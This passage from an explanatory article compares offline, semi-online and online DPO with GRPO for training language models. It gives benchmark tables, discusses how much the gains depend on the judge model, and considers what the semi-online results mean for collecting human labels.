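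Lanchantin and colleagues also varied how often they updated the model that wrote the responses. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all of them. In online DPO, the current policy wrote new ones at every step. In semi-online DPO, the responses came from an older copy of the policy, which the researchers updated every few steps.

| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena Hard |
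|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

Offline and online DPO use the same loss and scorer, so comparing them isolates the effect of fresh samples. Fresh samples added 5 points in mathematics, 30 on AlpacaEval and 23 on Arena Hard. GRPO, which trains on the scores themselves instead of best-and-worst pairs, did worse than online DPO by less than a point in mathematics, 8 points on AlpacaEval and 4 on Arena Hard.

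The small advantage of online DPO over GRPO depends on the judge. The chat results in the table use a GPT-4 model as the judge. When GPT-4o judged the same models, online DPO still led on AlpacaEval, 60.1% to 55.0%, but GRPO led on Arena Hard, 54.3% to 50.4%. The benefit of fresh samples was smaller with GPT-4o but still large, at 22 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena Hard. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore be specific to the GPT-4 judge.

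Both methods used the same scores, so the experiment cannot show which label a developer should collect. A judge who compared the responses directly might have chosen better pairs. DPO and GRPO also have different losses, and GRPO learns from the whole group of responses while DPO learns from two, so the label alone may not explain the difference in their results.

Both methods also have no training signal when the answers to a mathematics problem are all right or all wrong, because DPO has no pair to train on and GRPO's advantages are all zero.

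GRPO can run without fresh samples or absolute scores. *Humanline* (2025) describes an offline version that treats each pair of chosen and rejected responses in an existing data set as a group of two. The chosen response always has an advantage of +1 and the rejected one −1, the same values that Ethayarajh and colleagues used as rewards in their offline version of PPO.

DPO can also be trained online. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defends offline methods and argues that better losses might close the gap with online training, but also notes that many papers favouring that approach still recommend DPO if it uses fresh responses.

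The semi-online results matter most to a developer who wants labels from people. In mathematics, DPO did as well when it updated the copy of the policy that generates responses only every 100 steps (58.9%) as when it did so at every step. For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues reported only intervals of 5 and 10 steps. If an interval of 100 steps also worked for chat, their run of 1,500 steps would need only 15 rounds of new responses. People could compare the responses between rounds, but they couldn't keep up with training that needed new comparisons at every step.
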